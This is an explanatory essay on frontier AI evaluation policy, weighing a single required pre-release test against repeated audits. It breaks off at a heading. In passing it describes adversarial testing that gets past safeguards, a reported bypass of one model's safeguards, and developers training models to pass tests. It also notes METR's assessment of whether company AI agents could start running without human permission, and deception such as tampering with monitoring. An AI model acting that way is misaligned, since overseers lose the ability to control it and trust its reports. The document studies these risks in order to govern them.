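# Whether one mandatory independent evaluation before release is enough for frontier AI systems

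## What a required pre-release evaluation is and what the rules now demand

A pre-release evaluation is a test of an AI model completed before the developer, the company that trained it, offers it to outside users. The evaluation is independent if a person or organization outside the company carries it out. Developers already arrange many such tests voluntarily, and some governments and companies now want the law to require one. In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Some people think a single test before release is too little, while others think the law should not require any. Part of this disagreement arises because people use "release", "evaluation" and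 "enough" loosely.

### Frontier models and the moment of release

The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The same model writes software, summarises contracts and answers chemistry questions, so its maker cannot list its uses in advance. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is the model plus the interface, data and safety filters a company adds for a particular use. One model can be part of many systems, each with different risks.

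Because "near the highest level" is too vague for a law, most lawmakers have set a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its Senate version, covers models above 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It places its heaviest duties only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York use the same two tiers. The European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for such models assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

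A compute threshold is easy to check but is only a rough guide to danger. The US government's June 2026 scheme instead selects models by their results on a classified benchmark of hacking skill. This tracks danger more closely, but it would miss a model that was alarming in biology and mediocre at hacking.

Developers release models in roughly three ways. A developer may give limited access to chosen partners, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes that decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. A developer may instead give general access through an app or a programming interface while keeping the model on its own computers, where it can still add filters or switch the model off. Or it may publish the weights, the numbers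 that training produced. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A late evaluation is an embarrassment in the first two cases, but it is close to useless for preventing harm once the weights are published.

The legal definition of release therefore matters. Under the Illinois text, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is research or evaluation. This includes limited access for business partners, but not lending the model to a tester or a company's internal use of its own model. Illinois separately requires large developers to send the state, by default every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

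### How an outside evaluation runs

The evaluator typically starts testing a late development version of the model shortly before launch. It gives the model questions, tasks and staged scenarios, then scores its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned.

The results of an evaluation depend heavily on which version of the model the evaluator gets. The version meant for customers has safeguards such as refusals, filters and monitoring. Testing that version shows whether the safeguards hold, but it can hide what the underlying model is able to do. To measure that, the evaluator needs a version with the fewest safeguards, often called "helpful-only". The evaluator also needs to bring out the most the model can do through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further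 training, which is called elicitation. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model appear safe.

The depth of access varies too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator a full view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model. Outsiders often get only black-box access. Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an outsider with word probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture, and one with a helpful-only version has a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.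 Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven kinds of security risk from evaluator access, including theft of the model and evaluator logins that still work after the job is over.

Evaluators also need enough time, and the EU's code of practice gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most risks and methods. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit, and in the end it got four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's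 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evaluators give their findings to the developer, which then decides whether to release the model, fix it or wait. The public may see a passage in the "system card", the report that companies often publish with a new model, but it can include little detail about how the evaluators reached their results. Some evaluators publish in full on their own sites. Several have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which they disclose their working conditions and any conflicts of interest, which is how SecureBio's four days became known.

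Charnock and colleagues also propose a framework that matches depth of access to the stakes. They would accept black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, and they suggest white-box access with comprehensive information when the release decision depends on the result. Under this framework, a required evaluation with the power to block a launch would need the deepest level of access, but evaluators today mostly work with the shallowest.

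### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

People use "independent evaluation" for at least three different jobs.

In the first kind of job, the outsider chooses how to test the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, calls this a robustness assessment in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Such an assessment includes adversarial testing, in which people try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would.

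An outsider can also check whether the developer's own methods support its conclusions. If a company reports that its model falls just short of a danger threshold for doing AI research on its own, the outsider may rerun the tests. It may instead examine whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for example, may test general knowledge of microbiology but show very little about the ability to make a weapon. Or the outsider may review the whole argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum calls all of this "confirmation". Its report also describes outsiders who supply skills or staff that the developer lacks, which is useful but not much of a check on the developer.

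An auditor examines the company by reading documents and presumably interviewing staff, then reports whether the developer did what the law and its own published policy require. The forum's report does not cover compliance assessments, which are legally separate from evaluations.

The three jobs catch different failures. An auditor can truthfully report that a company complies fully with its safety policy, even if the policy is too lax to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. Tests of a model can find no problems at a company whose security is so poor that the weights will soon be stolen. We therefore need to know which job the evaluator is doing before we can ask whether one evaluation is enough. Most of the argument over pre-release evaluation concerns tests of the model, but the only outside review that any of the American laws below requires is an audit.

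### Four choices in every scheme

A voluntary evaluation scheme includes developers who were willing anyway and those who fear that staying out will look bad, while a mandatory one also includes developers who would otherwise decline.

A one-evaluation rule is a law that requires one independent evaluation before release and no independent review afterwards. The alternatives are staged review and continuous review. Staged review requires separate reviews at set points, such as before internal use, before limited release and before general release. Continuous review runs during development and after launch, with no fixed end.

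An evaluation is binding if an unfavourable result can block or restrict the release, and advisory if the developer may go ahead regardless. An advisory evaluation can still have consequences for the developer, through publicity or later in court, if somebody outside the company sees the result.

And who does the work: a public body, with legal powers and possibly secret intelligence, or a private one, which the developer usually picks?

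These choices affect each other. A voluntary scheme can hardly be binding, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Repeated reviews may happen on a fixed schedule or for each new model. Because the industry releases new versions every few months, a developer reviewed yearly could launch several models between reviews.

### Three meanings of "enough"

One evaluation might be enough in the sense that a competent outsider would, in the time available, flag most of the models that could do serious harm.

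A single independent evaluation before release might be enough as the only legal duty. Developers would still face lawsuits if their products hurt people, monitor their own models after release, and have reputations to lose. On this reading, the evaluation has to catch enough of the problems those other pressures miss, rather than nearly every problem.

A single evaluation might also be enough in the sense that it beats the feasible alternatives. Repeated review is better in theory, but if there are too few evaluators to do it properly, or if legislators will not pass it, a single evaluation should be compared with what would really happen instead.

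A hypothetical evaluation that flags six dangerous models in ten is a poor detector, but it could still be enough as the sole legal duty if liability and the companies' own monitoring dealt with most of the other four. It would also be better than a more ambitious regime that took five years to staff and then flagged five in ten. Pointing to the four missed models therefore doesn't show that the evaluation is inadequate as the sole legal duty, and comparing it with the slower regime doesn't answer the criticism that it detects poorly.

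### The rules in December 2026

The US federal scheme is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2, directed several agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". News reports, including Prairie Public's, described this as 30 days before public release, but the order's text places it before even a limited release. A previous draft had allowed up to 90 days, and the administration delayed the signing over concerns about slowing American companies.

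The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Developers get the results under the order only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the order sets no response deadlines and that developers have limited means to contest the NSA's designation.

The agencies finished designing the voluntary framework within their 60-day deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on August 3 that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI has separate voluntary agreements with five developers for testing before release.

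A second federal instrument followed on September 29, when six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them again, and a board committee to oversee the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document carries no penalties, names no supervising agency, and does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing a White House statement, reports that the companies later agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026. No federal bill on frontier AI has become law.

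The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside test of the model itself. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. The developer is to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their test runs without their express permission.

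The Code exempts developers from using an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was already judged acceptable or was on the market before the Code appeared. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capability, within a negligible margin, and raise no materially different risk scenario. This presumably helps smaller and cheaper models most, since a new flagship would normally score higher than the old one. The second is when a developer searched early and in good faith, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable. Developers could end up using this exemption in practice, since one advocate interviewed by NPR estimated that there are only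 a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

The Code comes close to a one-evaluation rule but requires more than that. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment, including the outside test, at least before they put the model on the market, and they reopen it if the risks change materially. In between, they run lighter checks at set trigger points, which don't require an outside evaluator. At every stage the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the evaluator has no veto. NPR describes the EU as merely recommending outside evaluators, which is fair for companies that have not signed the Code but understates what signatories commit to.

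Three American states have passed frontier AI laws, but only California's, SB 53, is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three follow the same template: large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model at or before release, and tell the state about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53, which is that companies have much of the expertise and should design their own safeguards, while government gets the means to check their claims. California and New York do not require developers to hire an outside evaluator. New York put its Department of Financial Services in charge of rules and enforcement, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for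 a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Alone among the three states, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance once a year, starting January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation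 of the act and up to $3 million for later ones.

That provision does not require the auditor to test a model, and the audit does not have to come before any particular release. So even after 2028, none of these American laws will require an independent evaluation of a frontier model before its public release.

| Scheme | Voluntary or mandatory | Once or repeatedly | Advisory or binding | Who evaluates |
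|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (June 2026) | Voluntary | Once per model, before limited release | Advisory | Public: NSA and other agencies |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Not specified | Advisory | Private auditor or evaluator |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary to sign; a commitment for signatories, with two exemptions | Before release, and again if the full assessment reopens | Advisory | Outside evaluator that the developer appoints |
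| California SB 53 | No outside evaluation required | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No outside evaluation required | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Mandatory audit of the company | Every year | Advisory on releases; fines for breaking the act | Private auditor that the developer hires |

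## The case for one required evaluation before release

The decision to release a model exposes everyone to it. Supporters of a required evaluation want an outsider to examine the model before that decision, while it is still easy to refuse the release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, refusal is no longer possible. Supporters also argue that a duty tied to one date is easy to write into law, that developers prepare better when they know a test is coming, and that a common rule is fairer than officials stepping in case by case.

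### What the advocates propose

Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, wants an evaluation that can stop a release. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. An independent evaluator, either CAISI or a licensed private auditor, would have to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the developer could not release a model that failed. Sexton objects that two of the main proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, do not require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

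OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory evaluation but gives the evaluator no veto. CAISI would examine the most capable models once it had the staff, and would recommend fixes. The developer would still decide whether to launch, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty. Khan (2026), in an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the result as a well-funded government red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) attached to a disclosure requirement. Khan contrasts it with the plan Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail.

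In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of the funding. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the US market. That week Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

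The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closest to a one-evaluation rule. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching.

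| Proposal | Can a bad result stop release? | If the evaluator misses the deadline | Outside involvement after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way (Sexton) | Yes | Not specified | Continuous evaluation |
| OpenAI | No | Developer may release | Annual audits and periodic technical assessments |
| Hassabis | Not at first; yes once passing is mandatory | Not specified | Work with developers on critical vulnerabilities |
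| American AI Security Act (MeriTalk) | Generally, until the developer carries out the recommendations | Developer may release | New review before a substantially modified version |

None of these advocates says one evaluation is all the oversight a frontier model needs. Sexton writes that clearing a model "is not the end of the job". OpenAI concedes that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show the government enough of how capabilities are changing, so it adds the periodic assessments. Gottheimer, whose bill contains the least about what happens after release, names accountability for rogue AI agents as a subject for further legislation.

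One could still defend a modest version of the one-evaluation rule, in which developers would also have to report serious incidents to the government and would remain liable for the harm their models cause. The reports and lawsuits would deal with what the evaluation missed.

### Why release is the moment to check

Before release, only the developer's staff and a few partners and testers can use the model, so refusing to approve release at that point protects everyone else at once. It also disappoints no customers, because nobody has built a product on the model yet. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal testing would shift safety policy towards preventing harm, when it might otherwise rely mainly on accountability afterwards.

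For a hosted model, though, the developer can still act after release. It can update the safeguards or shut the model down. It can also monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse and cut off accounts, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. Governments can intervene too, as the US government did in June 2026 with a directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide.

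An advocate can reply that these later powers are disruptive to use. Withdrawing a model breaks the products that customers have built on it, so the developer and the regulator will both hesitate. Withdrawal also can't undo what people have already done with the model. For example, a hacker who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software would still know about the flaw.

This is a good reason to check early, but later checks are still useful. A developer that learns of a problem in the third week can prevent harm from the fourth week on.

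### Published weights

The argument from leverage is much stronger when the developer publishes the weights, because it then loses all of those controls over downloaded copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases one-directional in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights, produced the framework jointly.

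The value of a later review depends on the chance that it finds a danger the first evaluation missed and the share of the harm that can still be prevented at that point. Suppose a later review has a 50% chance of finding a missed danger. If the developer hosts the model and can still prevent 80% of the harm, the review prevents 40% of it on average. If the weights are public and only 5% is still preventable, the same review prevents 2.5% on average. These numbers are invented, but later reviews do prevent less harm when the weights are public. Reviewers can still warn defenders, ask hosting sites to remove copies and inform the next release decision, but they can't do much about the copies people already have.

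Evaluation before release matters most for open-weight models, and legal requirements after release would add the least for them. These models are also the hardest to evaluate, because users can alter them. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. They want evaluators to have full access to the weights and to attack the model as a capable adversary would, for example by fine-tuning it for misuse. They also want the capability thresholds for concern to be lower than for a hosted model. An evaluator with only black-box access, which is what outsiders often get today, can't do this kind of testing.

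Even a thorough evaluation may leave it unclear whether to release a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading open models from other companies did about as well. OpenAI published the weights, although it concluded in its report that doing so could add new biological risks.

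One defence of that kind of decision is that the model's marginal risk was small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If comparable weights are already available, withholding another set achieves little. On this view, a required evaluation matters most for the first open model to reach a new level of capability.

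Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise total risk substantially even when each looks acceptable on its own. An evaluator who compared each model only with the last one could approve ten in a row and end up with a model that nobody would have accepted at the start. A one-evaluation rule would therefore need a fixed standard as well as a comparison with what is already available.

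A more basic problem is that open weights don't justify stopping at one evaluation. Publishing weights is irreversible, which weakens the case for review after release and suggests doing several reviews in stages before it. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in steps. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through a programming interface, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. At each step it could learn something and still decide to stop. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends a tiered approach, in which decisions about openness depend on demonstrated safety and context. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and would keep the weights of its top tier of models private.

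Some supporters of mandatory testing worry about singling out open models. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, warns against frontier safety rules becoming "open-weights policy by another name", and says most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. If that is right, a rule confined to frontier models would not apply to most open models. Hassabis says the proposed standards could cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. But excluding a foreign model from the US market would not stop people from downloading its weights, so an American evaluation protects Americans from open models mainly when the developer is within reach of American law.

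### A duty tied to a date

A duty tied to the release date is easy to check, because the evaluator either had the model for the required period before launch or didn't. A legislature can also attach a simple penalty. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make testing by the Department of Energy a condition of deployment and impose steep daily fines.

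Continuous review requires lawmakers to decide how much access reviewers get, how often they look, and what counts as obstruction. Incident reporting is also hard to define. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

The cost should be manageable too. Khan notes that testing a finished model is cheap compared with training one, so most of the money would go on expert staff and classified computing facilities. By Khan's count, the US has only about five frontier developers, which keeps the number of evaluations down. But Sexton considers CAISI's present budget far too small.

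The obvious objection to requiring only one evaluation is that models keep changing. Requiring a new evaluation for every update would be close to continuous review, but if updates never require one, the model people use in December may have little in common with the one the evaluator tested in June.

Medical device regulators have faced the same problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration specifies in advance which changes to a device containing machine learning are acceptable and which conditions trigger a new review, so that the manufacturer doesn't need fresh authorisation for every modification. OpenAI wants similar thresholds for later versions of AI models. Tse and colleagues suggest that a material change in the training data, the later stages of training, the architecture, the model's tools and autonomy, or how the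 developer releases it could trigger retesting. The developer would retest only the parts that the change affects.

This answers the objection fairly well, though the comparison with medical devices is limited. Most of those devices are narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still assess. It is harder to list harmless changes in advance for a general-purpose model. With triggers of this kind, "one evaluation" means one for each materially new model, which could be several a year for a developer that releases new models often.

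Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could keep a safe model off the market by not finishing its review. OpenAI proposes letting the developer launch when time runs out. Khan objects that this makes the rule weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The American AI Security Act combines the two approaches. Each review would take 30 days, with one optional 30-day extension, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports, and the developer could then launch if the government still hadn't finished.

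The right default when an evaluation is unfinished probably depends on the type of release. Automatic permission is tolerable for a hosted model, since the developer can still respond if the evaluator finishes late. With published weights, nobody can act on findings that arrive after release. OpenAI's blueprint sets the same default for both.

### How developers prepare for a test they know is coming

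An evaluation can improve safety before it begins, because a developer that expects an outsider to test its model has a reason to fix problems first or to drop a launch it can't justify. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a system of government approval would make this preparation start earlier, because developers would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model is safe to release, before development begins. Medical researchers call changing behaviour in expectation of review the sentinel effect, and have studied it in programmes that require second opinions.

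Early preparation also helps with a weakness in the argument from leverage. By the time of release, a developer has paid for the training and may have promised customers a date, and some faults are very hard to fix in a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable protections for open-weight models. Developers have to do this before training, so an evaluator who arrives three weeks before launch is too late to suggest it. A developer that knew about the evaluation a year earlier might already have filtered the data.

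Developers can also train their models for the test. A model may then score well on the questions its developer expected but remain dangerous in other ways. Hassabis proposes that the standards body build tests developers haven't seen and update its evaluations perhaps every quarter. That would help, but the evaluator would need considerable skill of its own.

The incentive also depends on what happens after a bad result. If the evaluator can block release, the developer risks losing months of revenue. Under OpenAI's plan, it risks embarrassment when the result is published, which will matter more to some companies than to others. A test also motivates a developer only until it is over. Anyone convinced by this argument should probably want further reviews, since each would give the developer another reason to prepare.

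### The same rule for everyone

The US government intervened twice in about five weeks during the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios. Sexton argues that such decisions look political even when they aren't, and that developers can't plan around them. From the industry's side, Lehane similarly complains that the government was testing models before it had finished its testing framework, and that developers needed a "consistent and repeatable approach".

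A required evaluation would help here, because every developer above the threshold would face the same test on the same timetable. It would not have prevented the Fable 5 directive, which came after release, when another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. If a law covers only the period before release, officials have to improvise with whatever other powers they have when new evidence appears later. To replace ad hoc decisions, the law would also have to state who can reopen a decision and on what grounds. Sexton accepts part of this and wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Equal treatment is a good reason to have a statute, but also a reason for that statute to keep applying after release.

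Sexton also acknowledges that giving a government agency power over releases could invite interference from the White House. A common rule doesn't guarantee equal treatment if the official applying it can be fired for a decision the White House dislikes.

### What incident reports and liability would have to catch

Under the modest version of the rule, incident reports and lawsuits have to deal with whatever the evaluation misses. They work reasonably well for hosted models whose failures start small. Suppose a model begins helping fraudsters in a way no tester thought of. Victims complain, the developer reports the problem and changes the safeguards, and the courts deal with compensation. The evaluation can strengthen this process, because a court will probably want to know why a developer ignored a safeguard the evaluator recommended.

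Whether lawsuits can catch what the evaluation misses depends on how the law treats a developer that passed. If passing protects the developer from lawsuits, the evaluation weakens that check. OpenAI says there should be no blanket protection from liability. Khan replies that this is a position and not yet a legal standard. Congress would still have to say how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether compliance is a full defence or only evidence of care.

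Neither liability nor incident reporting works well as a backstop against a catastrophe. Khan notes that liability after a biological attack doesn't undo the attack. An incident report may also come too late if the first incident kills thousands of people.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see what people do with their copies, so it has few incidents to report. Khan observes that this kind of reporting regime in effect exempts open models. It may also be hard to hold the developer liable for what a stranger did with an altered copy. The evaluation before release is then nearly the only safeguard.

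## The case for repeated and continuous review

A developer that hosts its own model keeps changing the product after the evaluation ends. It rewrites the model's standing instructions, connects new tools, loosens a filter that customers complained about, or sends some requests to a cheaper model. Supporters of repeated review argue that these changes make a pre-launch evaluation out of date, sometimes within weeks. They also argue that much of the danger comes from the developer's behavior, which model testing reveals little about.

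### How an evaluation goes out of date

The system around a trained network can change while the network itself stays the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this configuration drift. Turning on one tool or relaxing one filter can make misuse much easier. An evaluator who tested a model without web access has learned little about how it behaves once that access is turned on.

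The people using the model change too. Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out in *The Watchtower Imperative* that attackers keep inventing methods after release, and that some harms, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot companion, build up over months. Nobody can observe that in a two-week test, though simulated users might give some warning.

A simple calculation illustrates how much later reviews could help. Suppose a model is in service for twelve months, and at a random point a change by the developer makes it dangerous. If nobody reviews the model again, the danger lasts six months on average, until the developer retires it. With a review every six months, the average falls to three months, because a random change lands on average halfway between two reviews. Quarterly reviews reduce it to a month and a half, and monthly reviews to about two weeks.

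The first review after release reduces exposure the most. A single review at month six cuts it by three months. Moving to a quarterly schedule adds two reviews and cuts exposure by another month and a half. Moving from quarterly to monthly adds eight more reviews and cuts it by one more month. Continuous review could then cut at most the remaining two weeks.

All of this assumes that every review catches the problem. If each review has a 50% chance of catching it, six-monthly reviews leave the danger in place for four and a half months on average, and quarterly reviews for about three. So quarterly reviews that miss half of the problems do about as well as six-monthly reviews that miss none. These estimates are still optimistic, because they assume a second reviewer won't repeat the first one's mistakes.

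The numbers are invented, and the example treats each month of exposure as equally bad. If the change lets a thief copy the weights, a review two weeks later is nearly as useless as one six months later. Dangerous changes also aren't really random. The developer usually knows when it is connecting a new tool or loosening a filter, so requiring a review for each such change could work better than any fixed schedule.

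### Checking the company as well as the model

A developer can have a safe flagship model and still be careless. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate test can mislead. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the evaluator may not see the riskiest one. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside an automated system that splits the work into innocent-looking steps. A company may also guard its public interface well but leave the servers that store the weights exposed.

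METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has begun to assess companies as well. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set the goal of periodically assessing each company as a whole. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a first attempt, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The report considered whether the AI agents used inside these companies, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. Testing one model before launch can help assess the means and, to some extent, the motive, but the opportunity depends on the company's security and monitoring.

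This is a good argument for a wider review, but not necessarily for a frequent one. A company's culture and decision-making change slowly, and Brundage and colleagues think a deep look at them once or twice a year may be enough. The argument for frequent review depends on the parts that change quickly.

### The auditing proposal and its levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

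Each audit would carry an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4. The level measures how much confidence the audit's findings warrant, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
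| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
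| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor runs private tests, tries to get past the safeguards and interviews a few key people, but mostly takes the company's word. SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model would be short even for this level.

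An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence, gathered by rerunning a sample of the developer's tests, comparing release decisions with the written policy, and confirming that the model under test is the one customers use. These checks should expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively lying.

From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor looks for deception. One method is to account for the company's computing power, because a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing capacity. Someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company will cheat if it can, and they would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision using this level to verify, for example, a safety agreement between the United States and China.

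They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Full continuous review was therefore still a research project, although AAL-2 includes some continuous monitoring.

Within an audit, how often each thing is checked would depend on how fast it changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, check again after events such as a training run, a release or an incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing things such as the behaviour of the public interface. They would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of those conditions stopped holding, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had checked again.

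Money is probably not the main obstacle to repeated review. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and a far smaller share from the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and the figures may not include all the time a company's staff spend helping auditors.

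A more serious worry is that repeated audits become routine, and companies that face the same questions every year learn to produce the right documents. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when something looks wrong, and a separate body to inspect the auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. The United States created a body of this kind for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. These measures would probably help, but they require building two new institutions instead of one.

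### Anthropic's six-monthly reports

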